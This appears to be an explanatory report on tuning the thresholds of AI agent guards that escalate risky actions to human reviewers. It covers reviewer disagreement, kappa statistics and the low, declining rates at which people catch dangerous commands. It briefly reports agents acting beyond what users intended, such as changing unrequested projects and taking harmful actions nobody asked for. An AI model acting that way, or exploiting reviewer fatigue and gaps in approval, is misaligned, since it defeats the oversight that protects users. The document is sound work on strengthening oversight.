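# Calibrating AI agent guards to human reviewers who disagree and whose accuracy changes over time

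## What does it mean to calibrate an agent guard to a human reviewer?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending data over a network, and other software carries them out. An agent guard is another program that scores each action the agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer, who approves or rejects it. Calibrating the guard to the reviewer means choosing its settings to account for what the reviewer considers dangerous, how much of it they catch, and whether they catch less at the two-hundredth request than at the second.

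A developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing build, and the agent proposes to clear out stale files with the command `rm -rf build`. This permanently deletes the `build` directory and everything in it, without asking for confirmation. Usually nothing is lost, because the next build recreates the directory. But the command is the same when a colleague has stored the only copy of a signing key there, and in that case the key is gone.

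The guard can let the command run, or it can hold it and ask the developer, which is called escalation. The on-screen request is an approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared the prompts of production agents and found that most show the raw command on a single line and little else. So the developer sees `rm -rf build` and has to remember or check what the directory holds. Many products also offer an "always allow" button, which approves the current action and turns off the prompt for later actions of the same kind.

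### From a risk score to a decision

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives the usual decision rule in its simplest form. The guard assigns each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and compares it with a fixed threshold. Actions that score below the threshold run, and the rest go to the reviewer. If `rm -rf build` scores 35, it runs with a threshold of 40 but goes to the reviewer with a threshold of 20. A guard that can also block actions outright needs a second, higher threshold. In Turan's open-source guard, fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model instructed to return a whole number scores the doubtful ones.

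The counts below are invented. They show what two thresholds might do with the same 1,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Threshold 40: allowed | Threshold 40: escalated | Threshold 20: allowed | Threshold 20: escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (100) | 20 | 80 | 5 | 95 |
| Harmless (900) | 720 | 180 | 450 | 450 |
| All (1,000) | 740 | 260 | 455 | 545 |

A miss is a dangerous action that the guard lets through. At a threshold of 40, the guard misses 20 of the 100 dangerous actions, a miss rate of 20%. Its catch rate, the share of dangerous actions it does not let through, is 80%. A false alarm is a harmless action that the guard escalates. At the same threshold, it escalates 180 of the 900 harmless actions, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 20 cuts the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-alarm rate to 50%.

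Accuracy is a poor measure here. If escalating a dangerous action and allowing a harmless one both count as correct, the guard is correct on 800 of 1,000 actions at the higher threshold and 545 at the lower. A guard that allowed every action would be correct on 900, even though it would escalate none of the dangerous ones.

The reviewer can also miss a dangerous action by approving it, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a harmless one. The share of dangerous actions the pair stops is the guard's catch rate multiplied by the reviewer's. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of the dangerous actions that reach them. The pair then stops 48 dangerous actions at a threshold of 40 and 57 at a threshold of 20. The reviewer has to answer 285 more prompts to stop those nine additional actions. With a perfect reviewer, the same change in threshold would stop fifteen more. If the extra prompts lower the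 reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 50%, the pair stops 47 or 48 at a threshold of 20, which is no better than at 40.

### Three things that go by the name of calibration

In forecasting, calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a guard scores fifty actions at 30, meaning a 30% chance of danger, about fifteen of them should turn out to be dangerous. Statisticians check this with a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against score. They also use the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across groups of similar scores, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for dangerous, 0 for not dangerous).

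Score calibration in this sense is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a good guard. A guard that gave every action in the table a score of 10 would be perfectly calibrated, since a tenth of them are dangerous, but it could not distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. Halving both the scores and the threshold of a well-calibrated guard would make its probabilities wrong but leave every decision unchanged.

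Setting a threshold is a separate task. Someone runs the guard on a set of labelled actions, records the miss rate and false-alarm rate at every threshold, and picks one as the operating point. Turan reports two candidates. One has the lowest average penalty, given a penalty for each kind of error, and the other has the fewest false alarms among the thresholds that miss nothing. He calls this "calibration" and says he has not tested whether his guard's scores behave as probabilities.

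Calibration can also mean rater calibration, as in exam marking, where markers grade the same scripts and discuss their differences until they apply one standard. For agent actions, a team might judge the same twenty commands and agree on a rule, such as allowing a deletion when version control can restore the files. This produces agreement but doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a team could also agree to approve every `rm -rf` command.

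Calibrating a guard to a reviewer is chiefly a matter of threshold setting, and nobody can find the right threshold by studying the guard alone. A little arithmetic shows why. In Turan's price list, allowing a catastrophic action costs 50, escalating it costs 1, and escalating a harmless action also costs 1. (An action of the middling sort, one that merely ought to have had approval, costs 5 if it runs unasked.) Let p be the probability that an action is catastrophic and c the reviewer's catch rate, and suppose for simplicity that every action is either catastrophic or harmless. Allowing the action costs 50p on average. Escalating it costs 1 for the prompt, plus 50p(1 − c) for the catastrophes that the reviewer approves. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

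p > 1 / (50c).

With a perfect reviewer (c = 1), the guard should ask about any action with more than a 2% chance of catastrophe. The threshold rises to 4% for a reviewer who catches half, and to 10% for one who catches a fifth. So if deleting the build directory carries a 5% risk, the guard should ask the reviewer who catches half but not the one who catches a fifth.

A weaker reviewer ends up with less to review, which may seem backwards. This result assumes that the guard's only alternative to asking the reviewer is to allow the command. If the guard can also block the command or run it in a copy of the project, a poor reviewer is a reason to do one of those instead. The result also depends heavily on the ratio of 50. Turan says that he chose this number and that a less extreme ratio would change the best threshold.

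The formula also depends on the other two kinds of calibration. The scores must be calibrated for p to be a real probability, and people must agree on what a catastrophic action is.

### Two assumptions and where they fail

Turan argues that people who evaluate guards wrongly assume that every action has a correct risk label and that the reviewer is always available and reliable.

A developer on a laptop with hourly backups may label `rm -rf build` safe, while a compliance officer at a bank may want a signature before any recursive deletion. They can know the same facts and still disagree because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Turan provides indirect evidence of this. He had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments, and they agreed only moderately.

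His labelling scheme shows the difficulty. It has three classes: safe, needs approval, and must be blocked. "Needs approval" is a view about when to ask a person and hardly a statement about harm, so only somebody's policy could make it correct.

Some actions do have a correct label, though. Almost everyone would stop an agent from publishing a company's secret keys and let it list the files in its own project. The assumption of a correct label fails for actions between these extremes, which is also where a guard most needs help.

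Wang and colleagues appear to take the opposite view, since they call humans the only available source of ground truth on whether an agent's action fits the user's goals. The two positions are closer than they look, because a person can be an authority on her own intentions without knowing the consequences of a command she has skimmed. The developer who set the task knows better than any classifier whether she wanted the build directory deleted, but she may not know that it contains a signing key. A reviewer who did not set the task, such as a security officer approving actions for a whole department, lacks even the developer's knowledge of what was intended.

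The assumption of a perfect reviewer is easier to challenge. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight isn't available to review its actions. Reviewers can also be unreliable, and Wang and colleagues criticize security research for routinely imagining a user who reads every warning and never clicks "allow" out of fatigue. Turan adds that the guard helps make the reviewer unreliable, because each escalation uses up some of the reviewer's attention. A low threshold causes more escalations, so it leaves the reviewer less reliable than a high one would. He calls such a reviewer "endogenous" because the reviewer's reliability depends partly on the guard. So far he has shown the consequences only in a simulation with an assumed rate of decline.

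Some other researchers also avoid these assumptions, and Turan does not claim to be the first to do so. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to send to a person. Most of that work assumes the expert's accuracy stays fixed, but Turan cites one recent method that accounts for fatigue and another that limits how many cases each expert receives.

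He also limits the problem to cases where the judgement is subjective and the outcome comes late, such as agent actions, borderline content moderation and the sorting of security alerts. The problem does not arise if the truth eventually becomes known. For example, a bank learns in time which payments were fraudulent, so even when its software and human analyst disagree, it can score both against the same record and use whichever predicts better.

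Agent actions fall on both sides of that line. If the deleted build directory held the only signing key, someone will find out at the next release. But this check works only for actions that ran. When a reviewer rejects the deletion, nobody learns whether the rejection prevented a loss or merely delayed the work unless someone inspects the directory. Banks have the same problem with payments they decline. Many actions, such as installing an unfamiliar package, are risky but not certain to do harm, and for these even a good outcome proves little about whether the reviewer should have allowed the action.

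### How common human approval is

In April 2026, agent systems commonly asked a person to approve their actions. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems and found that 15 (71%) had some form of runtime approval, in which the user accepts or refuses individual operations while the agent works. Only limits on the files, tools and networks an agent can reach were more common, at 16 of 21. The figures come from public documentation, engineering blogs and similar sources, and a system counted if it shipped at least one such mechanism. They are a fair measure of what vendors offered, but they don't measure how many users left the prompts on or how many prompts a user saw in a day.

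The systems also differed widely in when they asked for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked before every shell command in its default mode. OpenAI's Codex automatically approved operations inside a sandbox, an isolated working area, and asked when the agent tried to act outside it. Devin, another coding agent, asked for approval of a plan and later of the finished code change. A reviewer's catch rate in one system may not carry over to another, since approving a plan and approving a shell command are different tasks.

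Wang and colleagues concluded that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but that soon became outdated. By March 2026, Claude Code had an optional "auto mode" in which a separate model checks each action in place of the user. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* described it as a research preview. Auto mode allowed file operations in the working directory, so `rm -rf build` would probably have run without a prompt, but it blocked mass deletions in cloud storage. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the company built it because people who approve action after action stop paying close attention to what they approve.

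Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic based the change on its own tests, in which the automatic check stopped more dangerous commands than human testers did. Business customers on other plans kept manual approval as their default at first. Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions generally. Codex has a similar optional feature, Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, a second agent approves low-risk requests and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

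People still review some actions in these systems. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. No mode automatically approves deletions that Claude Code recognises as aimed at critical paths, though users who bypass permission checks altogether can turn off the resulting prompt. But a person who sees only the actions that an automatic check has stopped or could not settle gets fewer prompts than one who is asked to approve every command, and a larger share of those prompts probably concern real danger. A threshold fitted or a catch rate measured when people reviewed every command may therefore be wrong for this smaller set of actions.

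## How much do reviewers disagree about which actions are dangerous?

Published agreement figures range from little better than chance to nearly perfect. People tend to agree when they share detailed written guidelines, and much less when each applies their own standard. Most of the figures come from benchmark annotators, or from people judging something other than an agent's actions. Turan's test is the closest of them to a working guard, but it used no people.

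### Three simulated reviewers

Turan put together 125 coding-agent actions and labelled them himself, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions a guard must block. He favoured hard cases. The right answer is unclear for 54 of the actions, such as installing a package or deploying to a staging server (a copy of a live system used for testing). Another 23 disguise something dangerous, such as an `rm -rf` command in encoded text. Sixteen look alarming, but 12 of those are harmless.

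A language model then labelled the same actions three times, playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Turan acknowledges that the results therefore show how a model plays these roles and don't measure human reviewers.

The three reviewer personas reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed most, at 0.71. The pragmatic reviewer's agreement was 0.47 with the compliance reviewer and 0.42 with the cautious one. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious reviewer. The majority label matched Turan's own on 74% of the actions, so a guard that always gave the majority label would still be marked wrong on about a quarter of them if it were scored against his labels.

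Turan concludes that such actions have no single correct label. That may be true, but a kappa of 0.52 is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems.

### What kappa measures

Two reviewers who call most actions safe will often give the same answer without reading anything. Kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

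Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among three or more. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure on the same scale. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and above 0.80 as "almost perfect".

Now suppose two reviewers rank all 125 actions from least to most dangerous and produce exactly the same ranking. One of them stops saying "safe" after the 45th action and the other after the 87th. They agree on the first 45, which both call safe, and on the last 38, which both call unsafe. They disagree on the 42 in between. That makes 83 agreements out of 125, or 66.4%. The agreement expected by chance is (0.36 × 0.696) + (0.64 × 0.304) = 0.445, so

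κ = (0.664 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445) ≈ 0.39.

These two reviewers agree completely on which actions are more dangerous than others, but their kappa is still only in the "fair" range, entirely because one is stricter than the other.

Turan's cautious reviewer labeled 45 of the 125 actions "safe", and the pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 "safe". Their kappa across all three labels was 0.42. These figures imply that the two disagreed on between 42 and 49 actions. On at least 42 of those, the pragmatic reviewer said "safe" and the cautious one did not. Two reviewers who ranked the actions by risk in the same order but used different cut-offs would produce a very similar pattern. If that is what happened, one risk score could serve both reviewers, with a separate threshold for each.

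People can differ in the same way. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) asked two software engineers to judge whether each of 50 programs written by language models was secure. The engineers used the same definition of security and agreed on 33 programs, a kappa of 0.36. The first engineer called 30 programs secure and the second called 17. In 15 of their 17 disagreements, only the first engineer called the program secure. Even if both had ranked the programs identically from most to least secure, those totals would limit kappa to about 0.51, so the difference in strictness explains much of the low figure but not all of it.

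Raw percentages can overstate agreement. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, had people score the tool-call risk of the same agent runs from 0 to 3, and their scores were identical 91.5% of the time. But two reviewers can agree that often while flagging mostly different actions. If each flags five actions in 100 and they have only one in common, they agree on 92 actions and their kappa is 0.16. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raised the *AgentBoundary* figure only to 91.7%, so when these annotators differed, they nearly always differed by two points or more, which is more than a slight difference in strictness would produce.

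### What an action does and whether it is acceptable

One tempting reading of the evidence is that people agree on what an action does and differ on whether it is acceptable.

Reviewers can agree closely on the basic properties of an agent's tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people independently label 120 tools that an agent might call, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. They labeled what each tool could do (read, delete, send, spend and so on), how sensitive its data was, and whether it could affect anything beyond the user's own environment. Their agreement was 0.88 (alpha) on what the tools could do and 0.89 (kappa) on each of the other two questions.

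Yan's paper also supports the second half. In one arm of an experiment on permission designs, 34 people without software backgrounds read the same descriptions of 18 scripted actions that an assistant proposed over a simulated day, and approved or denied each one. The whole study took participants about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the actions went beyond the task. Of the 34 people, 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet and 22 refused. Requests to read private messages and recent bank transactions also split them 12 to 22. Kappa over the seven actions, calculated from Yan's counts, is about 0.14. Excluding the one approved most often, a call to the airport, lowers it to about zero. Kappa depends on the mix of cases here too, since adding the eleven actions the task required, which people approved 94% of the time, raises it to at least 0.4.

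But people have also agreed closely on what seem to be questions of acceptability. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) had three annotators judge whether an agent's actions fitted the user's task, and *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) had a panel of experts mark the harmful steps in long agent tasks. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals who judged phone agents agreed fairly well even on borderline cases. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had pairs of annotators judge whether agents had stayed within their stated authority. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) covers requests and answers involving images rather than agent actions, but it had two people choose between allowing, warning, reviewing and refusing, much as a guard does.

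| Source | What people judged | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | What 120 tools can do | – | 0.88–0.89 |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Whether an action fits the task | – | 0.84 |
| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* | Which steps are harmful | – | 0.82 |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | 40 borderline outputs: safe, unsafe or a failed attempt | 85% | 0.75 |
| *Guarding with Judgment* | Allow, warn, review or refuse | 86% | – |
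| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | Whether an agent's run was safe | 80% | – |
| Lunghi and colleagues | Whether a program is secure | 66% | 0.36 |
| Yan | Whether to approve seven actions outside the task | 59% | 0.14 |

Shared rules explain the differences in this table better than the kind of question does. The panel behind *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* had guidelines, training and calibration sessions, to which the paper attributes its high agreement. Yan's 34 participants had none of these and were free to apply their own standards. Lunghi's engineers had a short definition, which counted a program as secure if nobody could exploit a vulnerability in it in the context of the task. Two experienced people could easily disagree about whether a program met that definition, even though the question sounds factual.

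The claim that people agree on what an action does also needs qualifying, because Yan's annotators saw each tool's name, description and input format but never ran the tools. They agreed on what the tools appeared to do from that information. The text of a shell command can reveal very little about its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which clears out old build files and builds the project again. What it deletes depends on instructions stored elsewhere in the project, so the same command can be harmless in one workspace and destructive in another. Two developers who answer this prompt differently may have the same tolerance for risk but be imagining different files.

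Agreement may also depend on what reviewers are asked to judge. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students classified 50 unsafe agent runs. They matched the benchmark's final labels about 85% of the time on where the risk came from and what harm it could do, but only 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had gone wrong.

These studies are therefore consistent with a weaker version of that interpretation. People can agree on what an action appears to do and, with enough instruction, on whether it breaks a stated rule. Without that instruction, they disagree about whether to allow it. None of these studies had the same people judge both what an action appears to do and whether to allow it, which would be the direct test.

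### What people take into account

Software practitioners say their decisions about what to let an agent do depend on much more than the command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98% said they were more willing to grant read-only access, 82% were more willing to grant access when the agent ran in an isolated environment, and 81% were more willing when the request had a clearly bounded scope. Trust in the tool or its vendor mattered to 57%. Respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files (69%) or to grant a request that did not fit the task (67%).

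One practitioner in the interviews was wary of deletions and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. For someone with those safeguards, running `rm -rf build` is an inconvenience at worst.

The survey also asked practitioners which permissions they would never grant. Of those who responded, 62% ruled out access to sensitive data, 56% administrator rights and 23% deletion. The respondents were volunteers answering about general categories, and those who left a box unticked would not necessarily grant that permission. Even so, a rule forbidding administrator commands would match the stated limits of only a little over half of these practitioners.

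*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) systematically lists the factors that can change an action's risk while the request stays the same: how harmful the direct result is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can still intervene, and whether anyone can undo it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in one version and is an intensive-care monitor in the other.

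Much apparent disagreement could arise when reviewers see only the command. Each has to fill in the context from memory or guesswork, and two reviewers will fill it in differently.

The same person can apply different standards to different kinds of action. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students tried a general-purpose agent. They gave it wide freedom to find files, but nearly all of them wanted to confirm each email before it was sent. They also differed in which tasks they would give it. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, while seven would use it for many everyday ones.

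### Level, pattern and occasion

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein classify such differences in *Noise* (2021), their book about unwanted variation in professional judgement. Suppose several reviewers score the danger of the same actions from 0 to 100.

Level noise is variation in the reviewers' average scores, and it corresponds to differences in strictness. For example, one reviewer may consistently score actions 20 points higher than another.

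Pattern noise is the disagreement between reviewers that remains after accounting for differences in their average scores. A developer who once lost a week's work may give deletions a high danger score and network access a low one, while a security officer does the reverse. The two could have the same average score and still disagree about half the actions.

Occasion noise is variation within one person. The same reviewer gives the same command a 40 on Monday and a 60 on Thursday, for no reason connected with the command. (If the answers drift steadily as a session goes on, that is a trend, and it needs separate treatment.)

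Kahneman and his co-authors treat occasion noise as the passing part of pattern noise. If each kind is a standard deviation, the squares add up:

total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The gap between 45 and 87 safe labels in Turan's test is a difference in level, and so is most of the disagreement between Lunghi's two engineers. Yan's approval counts are harder to classify. Twelve people approved the deletion and twelve approved reading the bank transactions, but the totals don't show whether they were the same twelve. If they were, a third of the group is lenient, which is level noise. If a different twelve approved each action, the disagreement is pattern or occasion noise.

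If a reviewer labels each action only once, the data can't show whether an odd label on a deletion reflects an unusual view of deletions or a momentary lapse. Telling the two apart takes repeated judgements. Another arm of Yan's experiment came close to collecting them. Its 35 participants first said how an assistant should handle various actions, then met those actions during the simulated day. In 56 cases, an action for which a participant had answered "never" later came up for approval, and the participant approved it in 24 of them. Some of these changes may have been sensible, because the second question came with a task attached and the first did not.

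### Error or legitimate difference

If reviewers disagree because they make mistakes, combining their judgments reduces the error. If three reviewers each judge 80% of actions correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. When reviewers give scores instead, the scores can be averaged, and if their errors are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers. Neither method corrects a mistake that all the reviewers share, and both assume that there is a right answer.

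*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers, including 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, these 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did. If people set their strictness by what was at stake, we would expect roughly the opposite. The survey relies on self-reports and measures how closely people look rather than how strict they are, and developers in such jobs may differ in other ways. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a lenient reviewer has weighed the stakes and found them low.

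The fullest case for the opposite view comes from research on chatbots. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the safety of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. Every person rated every conversation, so after removing 19 raters for poor work, the team had 104 ratings for each one, where three to five is usual. They call the differences between raters "diversity" and deliberately avoid the word "bias", because they believe that people's backgrounds shape what they find unsafe and that a dataset should preserve these differences.

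Safety experts also labeled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30%, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe; in only 4% was it the reverse. A team that used the majority vote as its reference would therefore get a far more permissive chatbot than one that used the experts, and averaging over more members of the same crowd would not remove the difference. We cannot tell from the labels alone whether the experts saw harms that others missed or applied a stricter policy.

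Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet distinguish sincere differences of belief from careless rating or a badly designed task. For example, they removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but a rater who honestly found nothing unsafe would also give every conversation the same label.

Whether a guard should ask before an agent acts depends partly on who bears the loss. By the arithmetic of the previous section, if a catastrophe is as bad for one user as 50 prompts and the reviewer is perfect, the guard should ask about any action with more than a 2% chance of causing one. For a developer with hourly backups, the same accident might be only as bad as five prompts, which raises the threshold to 20%. If a deletion has a 10% chance of going wrong, the first user wants a prompt and the developer does not. Both are right given what they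 would lose, so an average of their preferences would suit neither.

This defence applies to people deciding about their own files. It is much weaker when three administrators take turns approving actions on a shared database, because the data's owners get different protection depending on who is on duty. Even if each administrator's standard is reasonable, the organisation has good reason to choose one and hold all three to it. Occasion noise can't be defended this way in either setting, because a reviewer's tolerance for risk doesn't justify giving two answers to the same question under the same conditions.

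### When only the user knows what was authorised

In Yan's experiment, 30 of 34 people approved the airport call, though Yan counts it as overreach because the task never asked for it. A majority vote would label the call acceptable, while the reference label marks it as outside the task. The two labels concern different questions. Yan distinguishes whether the task authorised an action from whether the person wants that kind of action to happen automatically, after a prompt, or never. For example, someone may well want a prompt before the assistant pays for an airport ride they asked it to book.

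Yan could say what the task authorised because Yan wrote it. In ordinary use, only the user knows what a task authorises, and they leave much of it unwritten. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the user had not intended.

Outside annotators can't establish what a particular user had in mind by agreeing with one another. The three annotators for *When Actions Go Off-Task* reached 0.84 agreement on how to read a recorded task. Ten more might make that reading more stable without bringing it closer to what the user meant. The user's own answer is the reference for that, even if everyone else would have answered differently.

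But it is the reference only for what the user wanted, not for what the action will do. Another of Salerno's interviewees approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected.

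## How often do people catch a dangerous agent action, and does it change during a session?

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 people each encountered one clearly dangerous command while working with a coding agent. About one in seven refused it. In two smaller experiments, where people's only task was to judge an agent's actions, they caught 45% to 60% of the bad ones. Anthropic also found a lower catch rate among people who had already answered many prompts, but its figures can't show that any individual got worse.

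### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Such a prompt is a planted test action, a known dangerous action that never runs and is placed among real ones to measure the catch rate.

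Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The 95% Wilson interval is 11.6% to 15.8%, so chance in who took part makes little difference. The interval doesn't account for differences between these testers and developers working on their own projects.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average doesn't show how much testers differ. There would be about 143 refusals if every tester had about a 14% chance of refusing, or if one in seven read every prompt and refused any dangerous command while the other six approved everything. A guard that always escalates to the same person would have a weak reviewer in the first case, and either an excellent or a useless one in the second.

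Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused 14% of all commands at random would catch about 14% of the dangerous ones without recognising any danger.

### From 17% to 5%

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This suggests session decline, a fall in the catch rate as a reviewer answers more prompts. The comparison is between different people, though, because no tester met a dangerous command twice.

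Anthropic doesn't say how many testers the 5% is based on, so we can't tell how precise it is. One refusal among 20 testers would give an interval from 0.9% to 24%, which includes the early figure of 17%, while five refusals among 100 would give 2.2% to 11%, which excludes it. The overall average roughly limits the size of this late group. If the catch rate never rose above 17% at any stage, the group contained at most 28% of the testers, or about 300 people, and may have been much smaller, because a larger group at 5% would have pulled the average below 13.6%.

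Anthropic also doesn't say how the experimenters chose when to show the dangerous prompt. Even a random choice might not be enough, because a tester could see it after 50 others only in a session with more than 50 prompts. Unless all sessions were about equally long, the late group included only testers with longer sessions, who may have been hastier from the start.

Suppose, hypothetically, that careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch none, throughout a session. If 85% of the early group and 25% of the late group are careful, the catch rates would be exactly 17% and 5%, even though no tester's accuracy changed. That is a very large difference in the share of careful testers, so this kind of sorting could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. A better comparison would include only testers whose sessions passed 50 prompts, and check whether those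 who met the command early caught it more often than those who met it late.

Another possible explanation is that the later commands were harder to recognise. This seems less likely, because Anthropic's automatic check blocked the same commands at a steady rate however long the session had run.

Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. If testers in the late group refused harmless commands at that rate, they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command (5%) than a harmless one.

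By the first section's rule, if a catastrophe is as bad as 50 prompts, a guard should ask a reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous actions about any action with more than a 12% chance of catastrophe. For a reviewer who catches 5%, the threshold is 40%. Anthropic's figures give good reason to suspect that the right threshold changes during a session, but they are too limited to show how fast.

### Would developers do better on their own projects?

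The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have read deletion commands less closely than a developer who knows the disk holds the only copy of a signing key. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than someone working alone on a deadline. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Anthropic also describes the commands as "clearly dangerous" but gives no examples. Many real accidents start with a command that looks routine, like `rm -rf build`, and people probably catch fewer of those.

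It is unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its post but paid developers in the caption of its chart. If many of them didn't write software for a living, the result may be weaker evidence of how experienced developers read a prompt.

A low human score also helped Anthropic's case for making the automatic check the default. This doesn't mean that the number is wrong, but outsiders have only the company's summary to go on. Responses so far appear to be commentary, with no replication or fuller account of the method. The software developer Simon Willison, writing the day after the post appeared, readily accepted that constant approval requests make people click "OK". His request for independent confirmation concerned Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page take control of an agent.

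### What approval rates can and can't show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, they accepted 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

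That concession weakens the argument considerably. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous action. A reviewer who refuses every dangerous action and approves everything else has an approval rate of 99.9%, almost the same as the 100% of a reviewer who approves everything. A reviewer who refuses 3% of prompts could have caught all the dangerous actions or none of them, depending on which prompts they refused.

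The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have started proposing better actions. The set of prompts changed too. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The approval rate rose even though these changes would be expected to lower it, since they remove routine commands and the users most inclined to approve without checking. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures in the same way.

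The plan rejections show that users read some requests and refuse them. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design, and changing course is easy before the work starts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* provides better evidence for the contrast because it surveyed the same developers about both kinds of review. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. These are self-reports, and they don't measure how often people catch dangerous actions.

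Users also supervise agents outside the approval prompt. The same paper cites Claude Code usage records in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who approves nearly everything may still be watching and stop the agent when it goes wrong. A guard that learned only from approvals would miss this supervision and might also learn from approvals given out of fatigue, which is why Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

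Some harmful actions get through in ordinary use. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. We can't calculate a catch rate from this figure without a count of the harmful actions that users refused.

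### People who check and still miss the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that participants usually checked the agent's work, but often in ways that could not have exposed the fault. Anthropic's test might suggest a different problem, that people don't look.

In the experiment, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed the supplied tests, and one with a silent defect, which passed the tests but was wrong. Participants were warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. They were judging finished code rather than approving actions, and they could run the code and question the agent before accepting anything, so they had more information than a developer looking at a one-line prompt.

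They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor trying a reasonable-looking test with a cancelled charge revealed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the required tests. In 23 of these, the checking was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. Only 35 cases included a test aimed at the task's requirements that produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35, the participant had the evidence on screen but didn't understand it. In another four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

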